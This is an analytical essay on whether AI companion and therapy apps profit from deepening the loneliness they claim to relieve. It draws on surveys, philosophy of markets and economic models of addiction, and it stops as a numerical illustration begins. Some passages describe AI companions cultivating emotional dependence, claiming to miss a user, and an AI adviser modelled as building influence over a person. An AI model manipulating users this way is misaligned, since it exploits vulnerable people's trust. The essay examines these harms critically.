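# Selling emotional attachment: when AI firms market a remedy for harm that AI helps to cause

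## The argument and its five premises

AI companions simulate a continuing friendship, romance or supportive relationship with their users. Therapy apps offer psychological help, whether or not a regulator has cleared them as treatment. Companies sell both as relief for loneliness and distress. Critics argue that using these products can deepen the need that led someone to buy them, and that the seller may earn more when this happens.

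Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the case for such products in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. He said that "the average American has fewer than three friends" but that "the average person has demand for meaningfully more", perhaps "something like 15 friends". His default answer on whether AI would replace in-person ties was "probably not", since physical company is better in many ways for those who can get it. But he said that "people just don't have as much connection as they want", and he expected society to find words for why AI relationships are valuable. In another interview around the same time, according to TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he said that everyone should probably have a therapist, and suggested a personal AI as the next best thing for people who cannot get one.

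Zuckerberg's friend count is shaky. The magazine *Entrepreneur*, in an article republished by MarketBeat, guessed that he had in mind a 2023 Pew survey in which 40% of Americans reported three or fewer friends and 38% reported five or more. That would put the median at about four. The exact number matters little, though, because critics objected mainly to who was speaking. Axios' *In Meta's AI future, your friends are bots* (2025) asked whose interest the chatbots would serve, given that Meta's business depends on raising the time people spend with its products. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* pointed out that Meta already hosted AI companions, and called them deceptive and harmful. Zuckerberg himself linked the new product to the old one in May 2025, when he told an audience that people would want an AI that "understands them in the way that their feed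 algorithms do" (Fortune, 2025).

His talk of unmet "demand" for friends comes close to the standard definition of loneliness. The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes loneliness as the pain of a gap between the relationships a person wants and those they have, and uses "social isolation" for an objective lack of contact. It estimates that loneliness affects one in six people worldwide. Because loneliness is a felt gap, a product can narrow it without adding any people to the user's life, and a user can feel less lonely while becoming more isolated.

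### Who uses them, and how many

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes a companion from an ordinary assistant by its persistent character and its focus on a continuing relationship instead of a task. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* lists Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI as the main apps of this kind. People also confide in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the distinction blurs in practice, which is one reason estimates of the number of users differ so widely.

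The most careful American figures, which are also the lowest, come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, about 10% had used one for emotional support or advice, and 4% had used one for companionship. The shares for emotional support and companionship were 20% and 7% among adults under 30, and 2% and 1% among those 65 and older.

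Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a much larger number, classing 27% of adult internet users in the United States as "AI companion users" based on a survey in May. But that category includes anyone who has used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months, and amusement was the most common qualifying use, at 66%. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when feeling lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's figure for companionship. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 adults about companion apps specifically, found that 35% had tried one and 8% called themselves frequent users. Between one in 25 and one in 12 American adults, or roughly ten to twenty million people, therefore probably use AI regularly for companionship.

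Therapeutic use is harder to measure. In a George Mason University survey of 507 adults in December 2025, summarised in Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, 53.6% used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, about 15% of them or their peers daily. The sample is small, and "managing stress" is much broader than "emotional support", but wording alone seems unlikely to explain why the figure is five times Pew's. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites two national figures for teenagers: 12% use AI for emotional support or advice (Pew), and 18% use it for personal and relational support (the Rithm Project).

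Attachment, meaning an emotional bond that makes a person seek the other's presence and feel distress at losing it, seems to describe a minority of these users, though a minority of a large group. In Elon University's group, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 53% did not. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

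The public already leans toward the critics' view. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, 19% think the reverse, and 27% are unsure. Among adults under 30, the age group that uses chatbots most for emotional support, 49% said hurt and 23% said help. These are opinions about other people's use, so they don't show whether the harm is real.

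### The premises

Critics rarely set the argument out step by step. It needs five premises:

1. Technology, including AI, produces part of the unmet need.
2. Firms sell simulated relationships as the remedy.
3. The seller earns more when users stay dependent.
4. Use enlarges the need or the dependence.
5. Users' own choices do not correct this.

Together, the premises describe a loop in which people buy the product to meet a need, and using it increases that need. Only the second premise is beyond dispute, because the apps' own advertising establishes it.

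The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which contains two claims that could be true independently. Use might enlarge the need through displacement, meaning that time with the product replaces human contact. Use might also produce dependence, a reliance that is hard to give up and that continues after the benefit has gone. A user could become dependent on a companion without growing lonelier, or lose touch with friends and still be able to delete the app.

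If the third premise were false, a companion might still harm people, but its maker would have no financial reason to leave the harm in place. If the fourth were false, the firm would merely stand to gain from a dependence that its product does not create. The argument needs the fifth because markets normally correct for bad products when customers leave. Zuckerberg relied on this correction when Patel asked how to keep relationships with AI healthy. He said that "people are smart" and that "They know what's valuable in their lives."

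In the strict form of the argument, AI itself caused the harm that AI now relieves. This form needs all five premises, including the strong reading of the first, which counts AI among the causes. In the broad form, the harm may have any cause, such as social media, a bereavement or a move to a new city, so the argument needs only the other four premises. *Unwelcome companions*, DT Next's reprint of an essay from *The New York Times*, is a popular statement of the broad form. It argues that tech firms have turned an ordinary human feeling into a condition they can sell a product for, and that the product makes the feeling worse by helping people avoid it. The essay calls the result a "loneliness loop". It also recalls that the Harvard professor Robert Weiss was worried about a loneliness industry in 1982, decades before language models could be blamed. He told a conference that year that lonely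 people are "likely to explore any possible remedy, whatever its genuine promise".

Some of the best evidence for the strict form comes from an antitrust case that Meta won. The US Federal Trade Commission had accused the company of monopolising social networking. The court found that by 2025 people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends, PPC Land reported. Short videos from strangers, which AI systems select, had taken over. In a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, the judge wrote that a decade ago users opened these apps and saw updates from friends, but now they are more likely to "scroll through AI-recommended content".

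AI filled a space that news of friends used to occupy, and Meta, which put it there, now proposes AI friends, but this doesn't show that the change made anyone lonely. The share of time people spend on friends' news can shrink because their total time grew, and the judge noted that people now pass things on by private message instead. He also concluded that Meta favored strangers' videos in response to what consumers wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*. WHO does name digital technologies as a cause of loneliness, alongside poor health, low income, living alone and inadequate community infrastructure. But its figures show loneliness at about 24% in low-income countries and 11% in high-income ones, which would be strange if technology were the main driver. The evidence therefore supports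 little more than the first premise's limited claim about "part of the unmet need".

The strict form can also be true in a second way. Suppose a widower downloads an AI companion for reasons unrelated to technology, and the fourth premise holds for him, so that after a year of use he has fewer friends than before. When he renews his subscription, AI has become one of the causes of the loneliness he is paying to relieve. For returning customers, then, the fourth premise can establish the first, regardless of what social media did to friendship.

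### Cruel companionship

James Muldoon, of the University of Essex, and Jul Jeonghyun Parke, of the University of Toronto, give the fullest academic version of the argument in *Cruel companionship* (2025). They take their central idea from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant, who used "cruel optimism" for attachment to an object of desire, such as upward mobility or reciprocal romantic love, that promises a good life while standing in the way of one. People hold on to the promise because it helps them cope with daily life, but holding on keeps them from adapting to something better. In "cruel companionship", the object is an AI that offers intimacy but cannot return it. This version adds a commercial element that the dream of upward mobility lacks, since the AI companion belongs to a company that has revenue targets and can charge a monthly fee.

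Muldoon and Parke's "engagement-wellbeing paradox" concerns that owner. Users want to feel less lonely, while competition pushes developers to seek engagement, which is how often and how long people use the product. A developer can therefore profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to end, and a user who grows more dependent becomes a more valuable source of data and revenue. Muldoon and Parke concede that the two interests partly coincide, because a service has to be worth something to its users to sell. But they argue that the interests conflict when deeper attachment and better retention come at the expense of the user's wellbeing.

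They describe three mechanisms. The first is emotional investment. The app immediately affirms users who disclose something intimate, so they come back for more, and in time they may rely on it to regulate their moods, which makes it hard to stop. The second is unequal power. Only the human can get hurt, while the developer can change the companion's personality or appearance, or add new charges, without asking. The third is substitution. A user who started with the AI as a supplement to social life lets it replace social life, and loses practice at dealing with people, which is more demanding.

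Muldoon and Parke also argue that companions thrive where governments have cut mental health care and community services, and that the apps present a collective failure as a private problem that a product can solve. Users end up in something like what Berlant called an impasse, comfortable enough to cope but not moving toward repair. Gender and race, they hold, are part of the mechanism. Developers give companions feminine traits of docility and constant availability, or package ethnicity as an agreeable style, and these familiar stereotypes of service make the promise of effortless care more persuasive.

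This is a broad form of the five-premise argument. It attributes loneliness mostly to austerity and social disconnection, and less to technology. The paradox is the third premise, and emotional investment and substitution make up the fourth. The imbalance of power bears on the fifth, because users who dislike a change can bargain over it only by leaving an AI they may be attached to.

Muldoon and Parke limit their argument to adults and say that the dynamics do not affect every user. They present these dynamics as a structural feature of the apps that becomes dangerous when vulnerable people grow dependent. Their claims are somewhat inconsistent in scope. They sometimes say that companions "can" deepen isolation, which a handful of cases would prove, and sometimes that companions "structurally foreclose" real reciprocity, which would hold for every user, including those who are doing fine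 and never expected reciprocity from software. The article is theoretical and reports no new data on users. It supports the claim that heavier use goes with turning away from people by citing documented cases from Muldoon's own book, but such cases cannot easily show whether the app drew people away or whether people who were already withdrawing used it more.

They also leave out general-purpose chatbots because, they say, the financial incentives behind those are markedly different. Of the people in Elon University's group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. If the theory covers only dedicated apps, it leaves out most of the emotional conversation that Americans have with AI. The exclusion is also based on the type of product, although the argument is about incentives. Meta's assistant, for example, is a general-purpose chatbot from a company whose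 revenue depends on users' attention.

### The case for the products

Defenders of AI companions can point to users' own reports. In Elon University's survey, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after interacting with AI, while 16% said they feel worse. Half said that talking to it helps when they are stressed or upset. Only 7% said the bot at times makes them feel lonely, and 6% said it discourages them from talking with other people. Most (59%) would still rather talk with friends and family, while 11% would rather talk with AI, which suggests that most users have not given up on people. A survey of current users misses those who quit unhappy, and people who feel better after a chat may still be worse off after a year. But relief, meaning a reduction in felt loneliness or distress, is a benefit in itself, and some randomised trials also find it.

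For many users, the realistic alternative to an AI companion is being alone, not the good friend with whom critics tend to compare it. One of Elon's respondents lives in isolation because of poor health and relies on AI for company. Telling this person that human reciprocity is more valuable would not help. The software also does not always compete with people. Axios describes Noora, a chatbot with which autistic adults practised conversation and gained empathy skills that carried over into real encounters, and ElliQ, a robot for older people whose functions include reminding them to contact other people. Sara Megan Kay, who has had an AI husband since 2021, told Axios that most people who choose AI for companionship know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." On this view, anyone who would overrule competent adults about their own lives must justify doing so.

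The defence also replies that every seller of help profits from need. Dentists earn money from tooth decay and physiotherapists from bad backs, but nobody concludes that they want their patients to get worse. Public services may well have left lonely people without support, as Muldoon and Parke say, but that is a reason to rebuild the services, and taking away the app in the meantime would not help to rebuild them. Depending on repeat custom is not suspicious in itself, because people also return to things that work. The company earns the same revenue from a subscriber who renews for a third year whether that person is trapped or content.

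## Is it wrong in itself to sell attachment?

Some philosophers would object to that subscription even if the subscriber were content. They hold that certain goods should not be for sale, and they worry about commodification, the turning of something people used to give or share into something they buy and sell. Others object only when a sale harms or exploits someone. Only the second objection depends on evidence about how the sale affects users, and it needs a good deal of it.

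Suppose an ordinary customer, a woman of sixty who lost her husband three months ago, pays $20 a month for an AI companion that talks with her in the evenings. She is solvent and of sound mind, and she knows the companion is software. Has the company done anything wrong by selling it to her?

### Does payment spoil the good?

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, started from almost the same wish in *Markets, Morals, and Civic Life* (2005) that Zuckerberg described twenty years later: "Suppose you want more friends than you have." Sandel said that buying one wouldn't work, because a hired friend is not the same as a real one, "though he or she might be a helpful therapist". Payment destroys a friendship much as it destroys a Nobel Prize, which confers no honour once people know that the winner bought it. A kidney, by contrast, works in its new owner whether or not it was bought.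 Some goods fall in between, surviving the sale but perhaps losing something by it. One example is an apology, which a company in Tianjin will make to estranged lovers and business partners on a customer's behalf, for a fee.

Sandel separates this worry about corruption from a worry about coercion. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family may not be choosing freely, and a fairer society would remove that objection by ending his poverty. But if selling kidneys degrades the human body, it does so even when the seller is rich. Anyone who makes the corruption objection therefore has to say how the good should be valued, and Sandel accepts that people disagree about this in controversial cases.

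Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, gives the objection a liberal basis in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (1993). She argues that a commitment to freedom justifies tighter limits on markets than liberals had recognised, because people value different things in different ways. Market norms are impersonal. A seller owes the same thing to anyone who pays, need not ask why the buyer wants it, and leaves a dissatisfied buyer to go elsewhere. Friends respond to a particular person, sometimes refuse what that person wants, and usually argue before ending the friendship. The widow's AI companion talks like a friend, but the company sells it to her under market norms.

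Anderson's best-known example applies less well to AI companions. She objected to paid surrogacy because the contract requires the mother to repress her love for the child she is carrying. Nobody at the companion company has to repress love for the widow. If selling the widow a companion corrupts anything, it must be something on her side of the relationship or other people's idea of friendship.

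The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin offers an account of that damage in *Market-Inalienability* (1987). She distinguishes fungible property, which its owner can exchange for money without loss, from personal property, which has become bound up with the owner's self. She counts friendship, love, family and sexuality as parts of the self, and thinks that people who regard them as detachable goods with a price misunderstand what a person is. But she doesn't extend this protection to everything people identify with, because some attachments are bad for them. On her account, users' love for their AI companions would not be enough to show that the bond deserves protection.

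Radin also does not conclude that the law should forbid every such sale. One argument for a ban, which she calls the domino theory, is that once some people pay for a thing, everyone begins to see it as having a price and the unpaid version disappears. She wants to judge this case by case, since most people still value their homes and their work for reasons other than money, although both have a market price. She also describes a double bind in which letting poor women sell sex may injure them, but stopping them may leave them poorer still. Her compromise, "incomplete commodification", would decriminalise prostitution while banning pimping, recruitment and probably advertising.

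Lonely people face a similar bind. A ban on AI companions would end the widow's evening conversations without giving her anyone else to talk to. A rule that followed Radin's approach might let her subscribe but stop the company from advertising to the newly bereaved.

### Four tests for a harmful market

The philosopher Debra Satz thinks that talk of corruption gives little guidance about which sales to allow. Replying to Sandel in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, she agrees that selling friendship destroys it, but counts friendship among a few exceptions. A believer can buy a bible without thinking its price measures its worth. She says a liberal society gives people the right to be crude, even where paying for something is a tasteless way to treat it.

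Satz (2010), in *Noxious Markets*, argues that the markets we should block or restrict are mostly those that stop people from dealing with one another as equals. She tests a market for four things: extreme harm to individuals, extreme harm to society, weak knowledge or agency, and extreme vulnerability. The first two concern the market's results, and the last two concern the condition in which people enter it. A high score on any one of them can make a market noxious.

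Satz sets a high bar for individual harm. The outcome must be destitution or something else that leaves people below a basic minimum of welfare or of control over their own lives. Twenty dollars a month won't make the widow destitute. If she became so dependent that she could no longer decide how to spend her evenings, that might count as a loss of control, but a subscriber could be quite unhappy with her companion without losing nearly that much control. We can't tell from the terms of the sale whether the widow will become that dependent.

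Satz looks at general practices rather than single acts, so her objection could apply even though one widow's subscription cannot harm society. She notes that some markets, such as media, education and caregiving, shape the people in them. The social harms she lists include promoting "servility and dependence" and weakening people's concern for others. She is thinking mainly of dependence on other people, such as a bonded labourer's dependence on a creditor, and the widow is not in that position. Still, if millions of people grew used to company that never needs anything from them, they might become worse at caring for people who do. Satz also observes that people who can buy a private solution may stop supporting the public one, so cheap companions could weaken support for the community services whose decline Muldoon and Parke lament. Neither effect is likely to be large yet, because such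 a small share of adults use chatbots for companionship.

The widow's position looks weaker on knowledge. She understands what the product is, but grief makes it unusually hard to predict how she will feel about it in a year. Satz makes the same point about a woman who has never been pregnant and signs a surrogacy contract. All markets involve some ignorance, and Satz (2023) gives used cars and health care as everyday examples. But she thinks a seller cannot justify a deal that turns out very badly merely by saying that the customer chose it. The widow can at least cancel, which a surrogate cannot easily do. Satz also finds products based on deception troubling even when they do no serious harm. A companion that told the widow it had missed her all day might be troubling for that reason alone.

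Vulnerability depends partly on timing. Satz's typical cases are a desperately poor seller who accepts a terrible price and a buyer who urgently needs something that few suppliers offer. When the widow signs up, she badly needs company, but she can choose from plenty of inexpensive apps. After six months of evenings with one companion, she may want that particular one, which only one company sells. Using the product has then made her more vulnerable to the seller, even though no single payment was unfair.

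By these tests, the ordinary sale raises real concerns about knowledge and vulnerability, but judging whether it causes harm requires evidence. Satz would not ban it on these grounds, because she reserves prohibition for markets that regulation cannot repair. She would call for better information where people know too little and better alternatives where they are vulnerable.

### If it may be free, may it be paid for?

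In *Markets without Limits*, Brennan and Jaworski defend the rule that "if you may do it for free, you may do it for money." They allow for incidental limits. In a short statement of the thesis published by Georgetown University, they say that someone who has promised to give away a guitar may not sell it, but that the promise is what makes the sale wrong, and guitars in general may still be sold.

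Brennan and Jaworski (2015), in *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, mainly argue against the idea that selling something expresses the wrong attitude toward it. They say that the meaning of money depends on culture, and that some of these meanings do harm. If people reject life insurance because they see it as a wish to profit from death, for example, orphans have to rely on charity. Brennan and Jaworski conclude that when a market does good and has no other fault, people should change their view of what it expresses. They treat exploitation, harm and violations of rights as separate objections, so their argument does not count against Satz's tests.

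Sparks argues in *Can't Buy Me Love* that a purchase expresses a preference, whatever the culture. He holds that intimacy someone gives is a different good from intimacy someone sells, because love and admiration respond to a person's qualities and cannot be bought. Someone who keeps buying intimacy when they could have the unpaid kind shows a preference for the paid kind, and perhaps a poor one. Sparks concedes that a purchase shows little about how the buyer values goods they could not get. The widow cannot have her husband back, and three months after the funeral she may not be up to making friends, so her subscription expresses no contempt for friendship. If she kept it for ten years and left her neighbours' invitations unanswered, it would look more like a preference for paid intimacy over friendship.

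Brennan and Jaworski (2018), in *Come On, Come On, Love Me for the Money*, reply that people can buy such things without having defective preferences, and that Sparks hasn't shown that acting on a defective preference is wrong. The second reply seems right in the widow's case. If she came to prefer the app to her neighbours, her friends might regret it for her sake, but it is hard to see whom she would have wronged.

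The rule is most useful for finding out what critics object to. Suppose a charity gave the widow the same app for free. If the app still told her that it missed her and steered her away from her friends, most critics would still object, so the charge cannot be what bothers them. If they had no complaint about the charity's app, Brennan and Jaworski could fairly ask why charging $20 would make it wrong. One answer is that the fee gives the seller a reason to keep her subscribed, but that is the third premise, which is about incentives rather than what money symbolises.

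### Paying people to care

Therapists, care workers and people who rent themselves out as friends by the hour all take money for attention, and few of us think this wrongs their clients. Satz points out that a paid carer can still feel attached to the children she looks after. The parents buy her time and effort, and the affection, if it comes, is extra. A therapist's warmth serves a purpose beyond the relationship, and she succeeds when the client no longer needs her. A rented friend pretends for an agreed number of hours, and the client knows it. All of them are paid, so payment alone cannot make an AI companion objectionable.

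The classic worry about such work is that it harms the worker. The American sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in *The Managed Heart* (1983) for managing one's feelings, or how one shows them, as part of a paid job. She studied flight attendants, whose airline expected them to be warm to rude passengers, and bill collectors, whose employers wanted the reverse. Some workers only faked the emotion, while others talked themselves into feeling it, and Hochschild feared that they would lose touch with their own feelings.

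Eva Illouz, also a sociologist, looked more at what buyers get. In *Emotions as Commodities* (2018), a collection she edited, she used the word "emodities" for goods whose value lies in the feelings they help to produce. The book's examples include greeting cards, psychotherapy and holiday resorts that sell relaxation. Firms were selling feelings long before chatbots existed. Unlike a greeting card, though, an AI companion replies, and part of what it offers is the appearance of feeling something too.

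Software replaces Hochschild's worker, so nobody has to smile through a bad shift, which counts in the product's favour. But a worker's limits protect the client. Carers get tired and go home, therapists decline to see someone every evening, and either may disobey an employer when a client is getting worse. The widow's companion is available at three in the morning, and the company's design determines whether it suggests that she ring her sister.

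### Control over the companion

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, thinks the important difference between AI companionship and human care is who controls the other party. Parents can set a nanny's hours, ask her to be stricter about bedtime and dismiss her, but they cannot rewrite her temperament. The company behind an AI companion can specify how it responds, change that without anyone's consent, and replace the underlying model while the conversation appears to continue. If a friend turns cold, one can ask the friend why. The widow can ask her companion the same question, but the people who changed it are not in the conversation.

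Lange compares the company to a firm that trains its financial advisers to win clients' trust over many months. Because the firm set out to create that reliance and profited from it, it has duties that a disclaimer in the contract cannot cancel. He concludes that, unless there are weightier reasons in its favor, it is wrong to design a product that invites the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping the power to rewrite one side of that relationship. It would be wrong even if no harmful update occurred and even if a non-profit did it, although a company that makes money this way has a weaker excuse.

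This is convincing about duties but less so about expectations. Lange holds that even users who know they are talking to software come to expect commitment, because the design encourages it. That may well be true, but a natural expectation isn't always a reasonable one. A viewer who is distraught when a television series ends has no claim against the studio. Lange answers that fiction doesn't draw people into a sustained two-way exchange, which is a real difference, though perhaps one of degree. The company probably owes the widow, who knows what she bought, fair notice and reasonably stable terms, but it seems too much to say that it owes her what a friend would.

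The seller also controls the price. A companion company sets the monthly charge and influences how attached its customers become, which affects how much they will pay. No human carer is in a comparable position. A therapist can raise her fees, but she cannot quickly redesign herself to make it harder for clients to leave. The company may never use its influence over attachment to support a higher price, but the widow has no good way of telling whether it does.

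### A friend or an imitation?

The widow's attachment to her AI companion is real enough. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of these products show all four established markers of attachment: they seek to stay close, feel distress at separation, turn to the companion for comfort, and use it as a secure base. But the widow doesn't need to buy her own feelings. She is paying for the companion's side of the relationship, and philosophers disagree about whether that side exists.

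Aristotle ranked friendships of utility and pleasure below friendships of virtue, in which each person values the other's character. Danaher (2019), in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, argues that a robot can plausibly be a friend even in this highest sense. Critics reply that such friends must care about each other and be sincere, and that a machine only imitates care and sincerity. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, Danaher answers that nobody has direct access to a human friend's mind either. On his view, we credit our friends with care because of "certain consistent performances", and it would be arbitrary not to credit a robot that performs equally well. Danaher also argues, more modestly, that robots that fall short of this ideal can still fill other friendship roles and enhance friendships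 between people.

The modest claim is plausible, but the ambitious one conflates care with the evidence for it. We revise our opinion of an attentive friend when we learn that he was after an inheritance, even if his behaviour was impeccable. With a companion, everyone knows from the start that a company built the software to sound caring and makes money from it. Lange's analysis also raises a problem for Danaher on his own terms, because even if consistent performance is what counts, a companion performs consistently only as long as its maker wants it to.

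Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, is much harsher. According to the university's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, he argues that AI companions promoted as substitutes for social contact offer only an illusion of connection and are profoundly unethical.

If Danaher is right that robots can be real friends, the corruption objection applies in full, and the defence of robot friendship becomes an argument against selling it. The company would own a real friend, charge the customer for the friendship, and end it if a payment failed. Radin opposes the sale of babies because putting a price on a child also puts a price on every attribute the child has. Anything capable of true friendship would seem to have a similar claim not to be treated as merchandise.

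If the companion is an imitation, the company hasn't sold friendship, so the sale can hardly have corrupted it, just as selling novels about friendship doesn't corrupt friendship. Critics can instead object that the company passes the imitation off as the real thing, which is deception and comes under Satz's test of knowledge. Or they can object that imitations drive out real friendship, which is a version of Radin's domino theory and requires evidence. The imitation view seems to describe present products better, and users like Sara Megan Kay, who say they know what they are getting into, appear to share it.

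Someone who takes the other view and shares Sandel's idea of friendship can condemn the sale without evidence from trials, and proof that the widow was thriving would not change their mind. For the same reason, the corruption objection cannot support the third and fourth premises. Showing that companies earn more from dependent users requires evidence about revenue, and showing that use enlarges the need requires evidence about what happens to people like the widow after months of evenings with the app. A company could degrade friendship in the way Sandel fears and still leave all its customers less lonely.

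## How a remedy can raise the demand for itself

A product can increase the need it serves even when it works as advertised. Arlie Hochschild, the sociologist who introduced the term "emotional labour", described one way this happens in *The Outsourced Self* (2012), a book about Americans who pay for help with their private lives. She interviewed more than 100 people for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Outsourcing your life* (2012). The services included dating coaches, rented friends and professional potty trainers.

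The Society Pages, a sociology website, quotes Hochschild's account of the cycle. People who are anxious, isolated and short of time turn to paid personal services. To pay for these they work longer hours, which leaves them less time for family, friends and neighbours. They and the people around them become less likely to ask each other for help, so the next time they need something, a paid service is the obvious choice. In a passage quoted in CSC Movement's *Self, Sourcing and Society*, Hochschild wrote that the more the market dominates, "the more hooked we get on what it sells". She did not condemn the buyers, though, and told readers that "we are not going back."

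The step about longer hours is doubtful. Jacobs and Gerson, in *Understanding Changes in American Working Time*, found that the average employed man worked 43.5 hours a week in 1970 and 43.1 in 2000, while the average for employed women went from 37.0 to 37.1. Paid work per adult did rise, because more women took jobs. But a couple with two jobs may buy help because both partners work, which reverses Hochschild's order of events. She also contrasts the present with a rather rosy past, the village of Turner, where neighbours lent each other sugar and watched each other's homes, and not everyone's past looked like that. Dissent's *Love in the Time of Privatization* called the book "brilliant but flawed".

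The doubtful step hardly applies to an AI companion, which at $20 a month costs a typical American worker less than an hour's pay. Two other parts of the cycle still apply. People can't spend the same evening with both the app and their neighbours, and friends who stop hearing from someone tend to stop calling.

### Substitutes for something shared

The economists Stefano Bartolini and Luigi Bonatti built a similar cycle into models of economic growth. Their 2002 paper, *Environmental and social degradation as the engine of economic growth*, assumes that households can satisfy a want either by using a free, shared resource, which may be environmental or social, or by buying a private good. The resource renews itself less well as the economy produces more, though no single firm does noticeable damage.

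Suppose the resource is a river where families swim. When the river gets dirty, families join private pools and work overtime to afford them. Their extra work adds to production, which makes the river dirtier, so more families join pools. The economy grows partly because people are replacing something they used to get for free. Bartolini and Bonatti showed that such an economy can follow more than one path and may settle into hard work and high consumption, even though everyone would be better off with less of both.

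In a later model the buyers are firms and the shared resource is social capital, meaning trust, honesty and a work ethic. Bartolini and Bonatti (2007), in *Endogenous growth, decline in social capital and expansion of market activities*, assumed that firms need protection from cheating. They get it free from social capital, or they pay for guards, lawyers and monitoring. Social capital changes according to this rule, in which ρ and ξ are positive constants:

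growth rate of social capital = ρ × (social capital ÷ market output − ξ)

Social capital therefore shrinks whenever it is too small relative to the economy. If paid protection is a perfect substitute for trust, the model has at most two paths of steady growth. In Bartolini and Bonatti's numerical example, households on the first path work 60% of their available time, the economy grows by about 1.5% per period, and social capital keeps pace. On the second path, they work about 62% of the time and the economy grows by 1.8%, but social capital falls towards zero. The first path is unstable, so an economy that starts with too little trust for its size drifts to the second, where growth can continue indefinitely despite the loss of trust.

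Faster growth in this model does not mean that people are better off. Antoci, Sacco and Vanin (2001), in *Economic Growth and Social Poverty*, reached a similar result with a model in which people shift time from social to private activities, so growth and well-being can move in opposite directions.

These models show that the cycle is coherent, but not that it happens, because the rule above assumes that markets erode trust. Bartolini and Bonatti acknowledge that people also socialise at work, but they assume that the net effect is still negative and call for systematic evidence on its size. They note that guards and supervisors grew from 10.8% of the American labour force in 1966 to 17.9% in 2002. That fits their model, but it would also fit an economy with more shops and offices to supervise.

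With AI companions, the shared resource is people who have time to talk. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) points out that when users give their attention to an AI companion, their relatives and friends also lose company and support. If the widow spends her Thursday evenings with the app instead of on the phone to her sister, the sister loses those conversations too, and may download a companion app herself. AI companionship is still too rare to have changed how much company is available in general, but one person's use could already lead to another's within a family or between two friends.

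### When past use raises the value of present use

In Bartolini and Bonatti's models, people buy more of the substitute because the alternative has got worse. They may also want more of a product simply because they have used it before. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, gave the standard economic account of this. Past use builds up a stock, S, which they call consumption capital. Current use, c, adds to the stock, while the effects of earlier use fade at a rate δ:

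dS/dt = c − δS

A person is potentially addicted, on their definition, if using more now leads that person to use more later. For this to happen, past use has to make present use more rewarding, but that is not enough. Someone who looks ahead also counts the future cost of adding to the stock, and for a harmful product this cost rises as the stock grows. Use feeds on itself only if the extra reward outweighs the extra cost, which Becker and Murphy express as

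(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

Here α_cS is the amount by which a larger stock raises the value of one more unit of use. The term α_SS is negative, and its size reflects how fast the burden of the stock grows. The person discounts the future at rate σ. People who care little about the future are therefore more prone to harmful addictions, and the same product can be addictive for one person and not for another.

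This definition of addiction is much wider than the everyday one. Becker and Murphy's examples include jogging, religion, music and "other people". An AI companion that has stored a year of conversations may well be more useful than a new one, and an attachment that grows for that reason need not be bad. In a harmful addiction, past use also makes the same amount of present use less satisfying, which is known as tolerance.

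Strong addictions have a tipping point. Below a certain stock of past use, use dwindles to nothing, and above it, use climbs to a high level. For this reason, Becker and Murphy expect many people to abstain from very addictive goods, many to use them heavily and few to fall in between. They also argue that a stressful event, such as a divorce or losing a job, can start a lasting addiction even if the stress is temporary. Bereavement could presumably do the same, so the widow may be signing up when she is most likely to be pushed past the tipping point. AI companions may not be unusually addictive, though. In a 21-day trial described by De Freitas, a daily word game was more habit-forming than a chatbot companion.

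In Becker and Murphy's model, addicts foresee what their use will do to them and follow the best plan available, given their preferences. If the widow were like this, her growing use would not be evidence that the app had trapped her. But many people who depend on something plan to stop tomorrow and then keep putting it off.

In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Kőszegi tested the theory on cigarettes, using tax rises that American states had passed but not yet brought into effect. Smokers cut down before the higher prices arrived, so they were looking ahead. But Gruber and Kőszegi showed that a model in which smokers have self-control problems makes the same prediction. These smokers also look ahead, but they always give extra weight to the present, so they keep breaking their own plans. They harm themselves by their own standards, which smokers in Becker and Murphy's model never do.

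A third kind of buyer does not foresee the habit at all. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) cites a 2024 model by Triviza in which a monopolist sells to such people below cost at first, and above marginal cost once they have formed the habit. The paper's own model concerns an AI adviser whose messages increase its influence over a person. In Becker and Murphy's model, impatient users become addicted through their own choices. In the paper's model, the adviser does the planning, and it gains from cultivating influence only if it is patient enough to wait for the return. A company that designs an AI companion could be in a similar position, planning several years ahead for customers who are thinking about this evening.

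### An illustration with numbers

A simple model helps to separate growing use from harm. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

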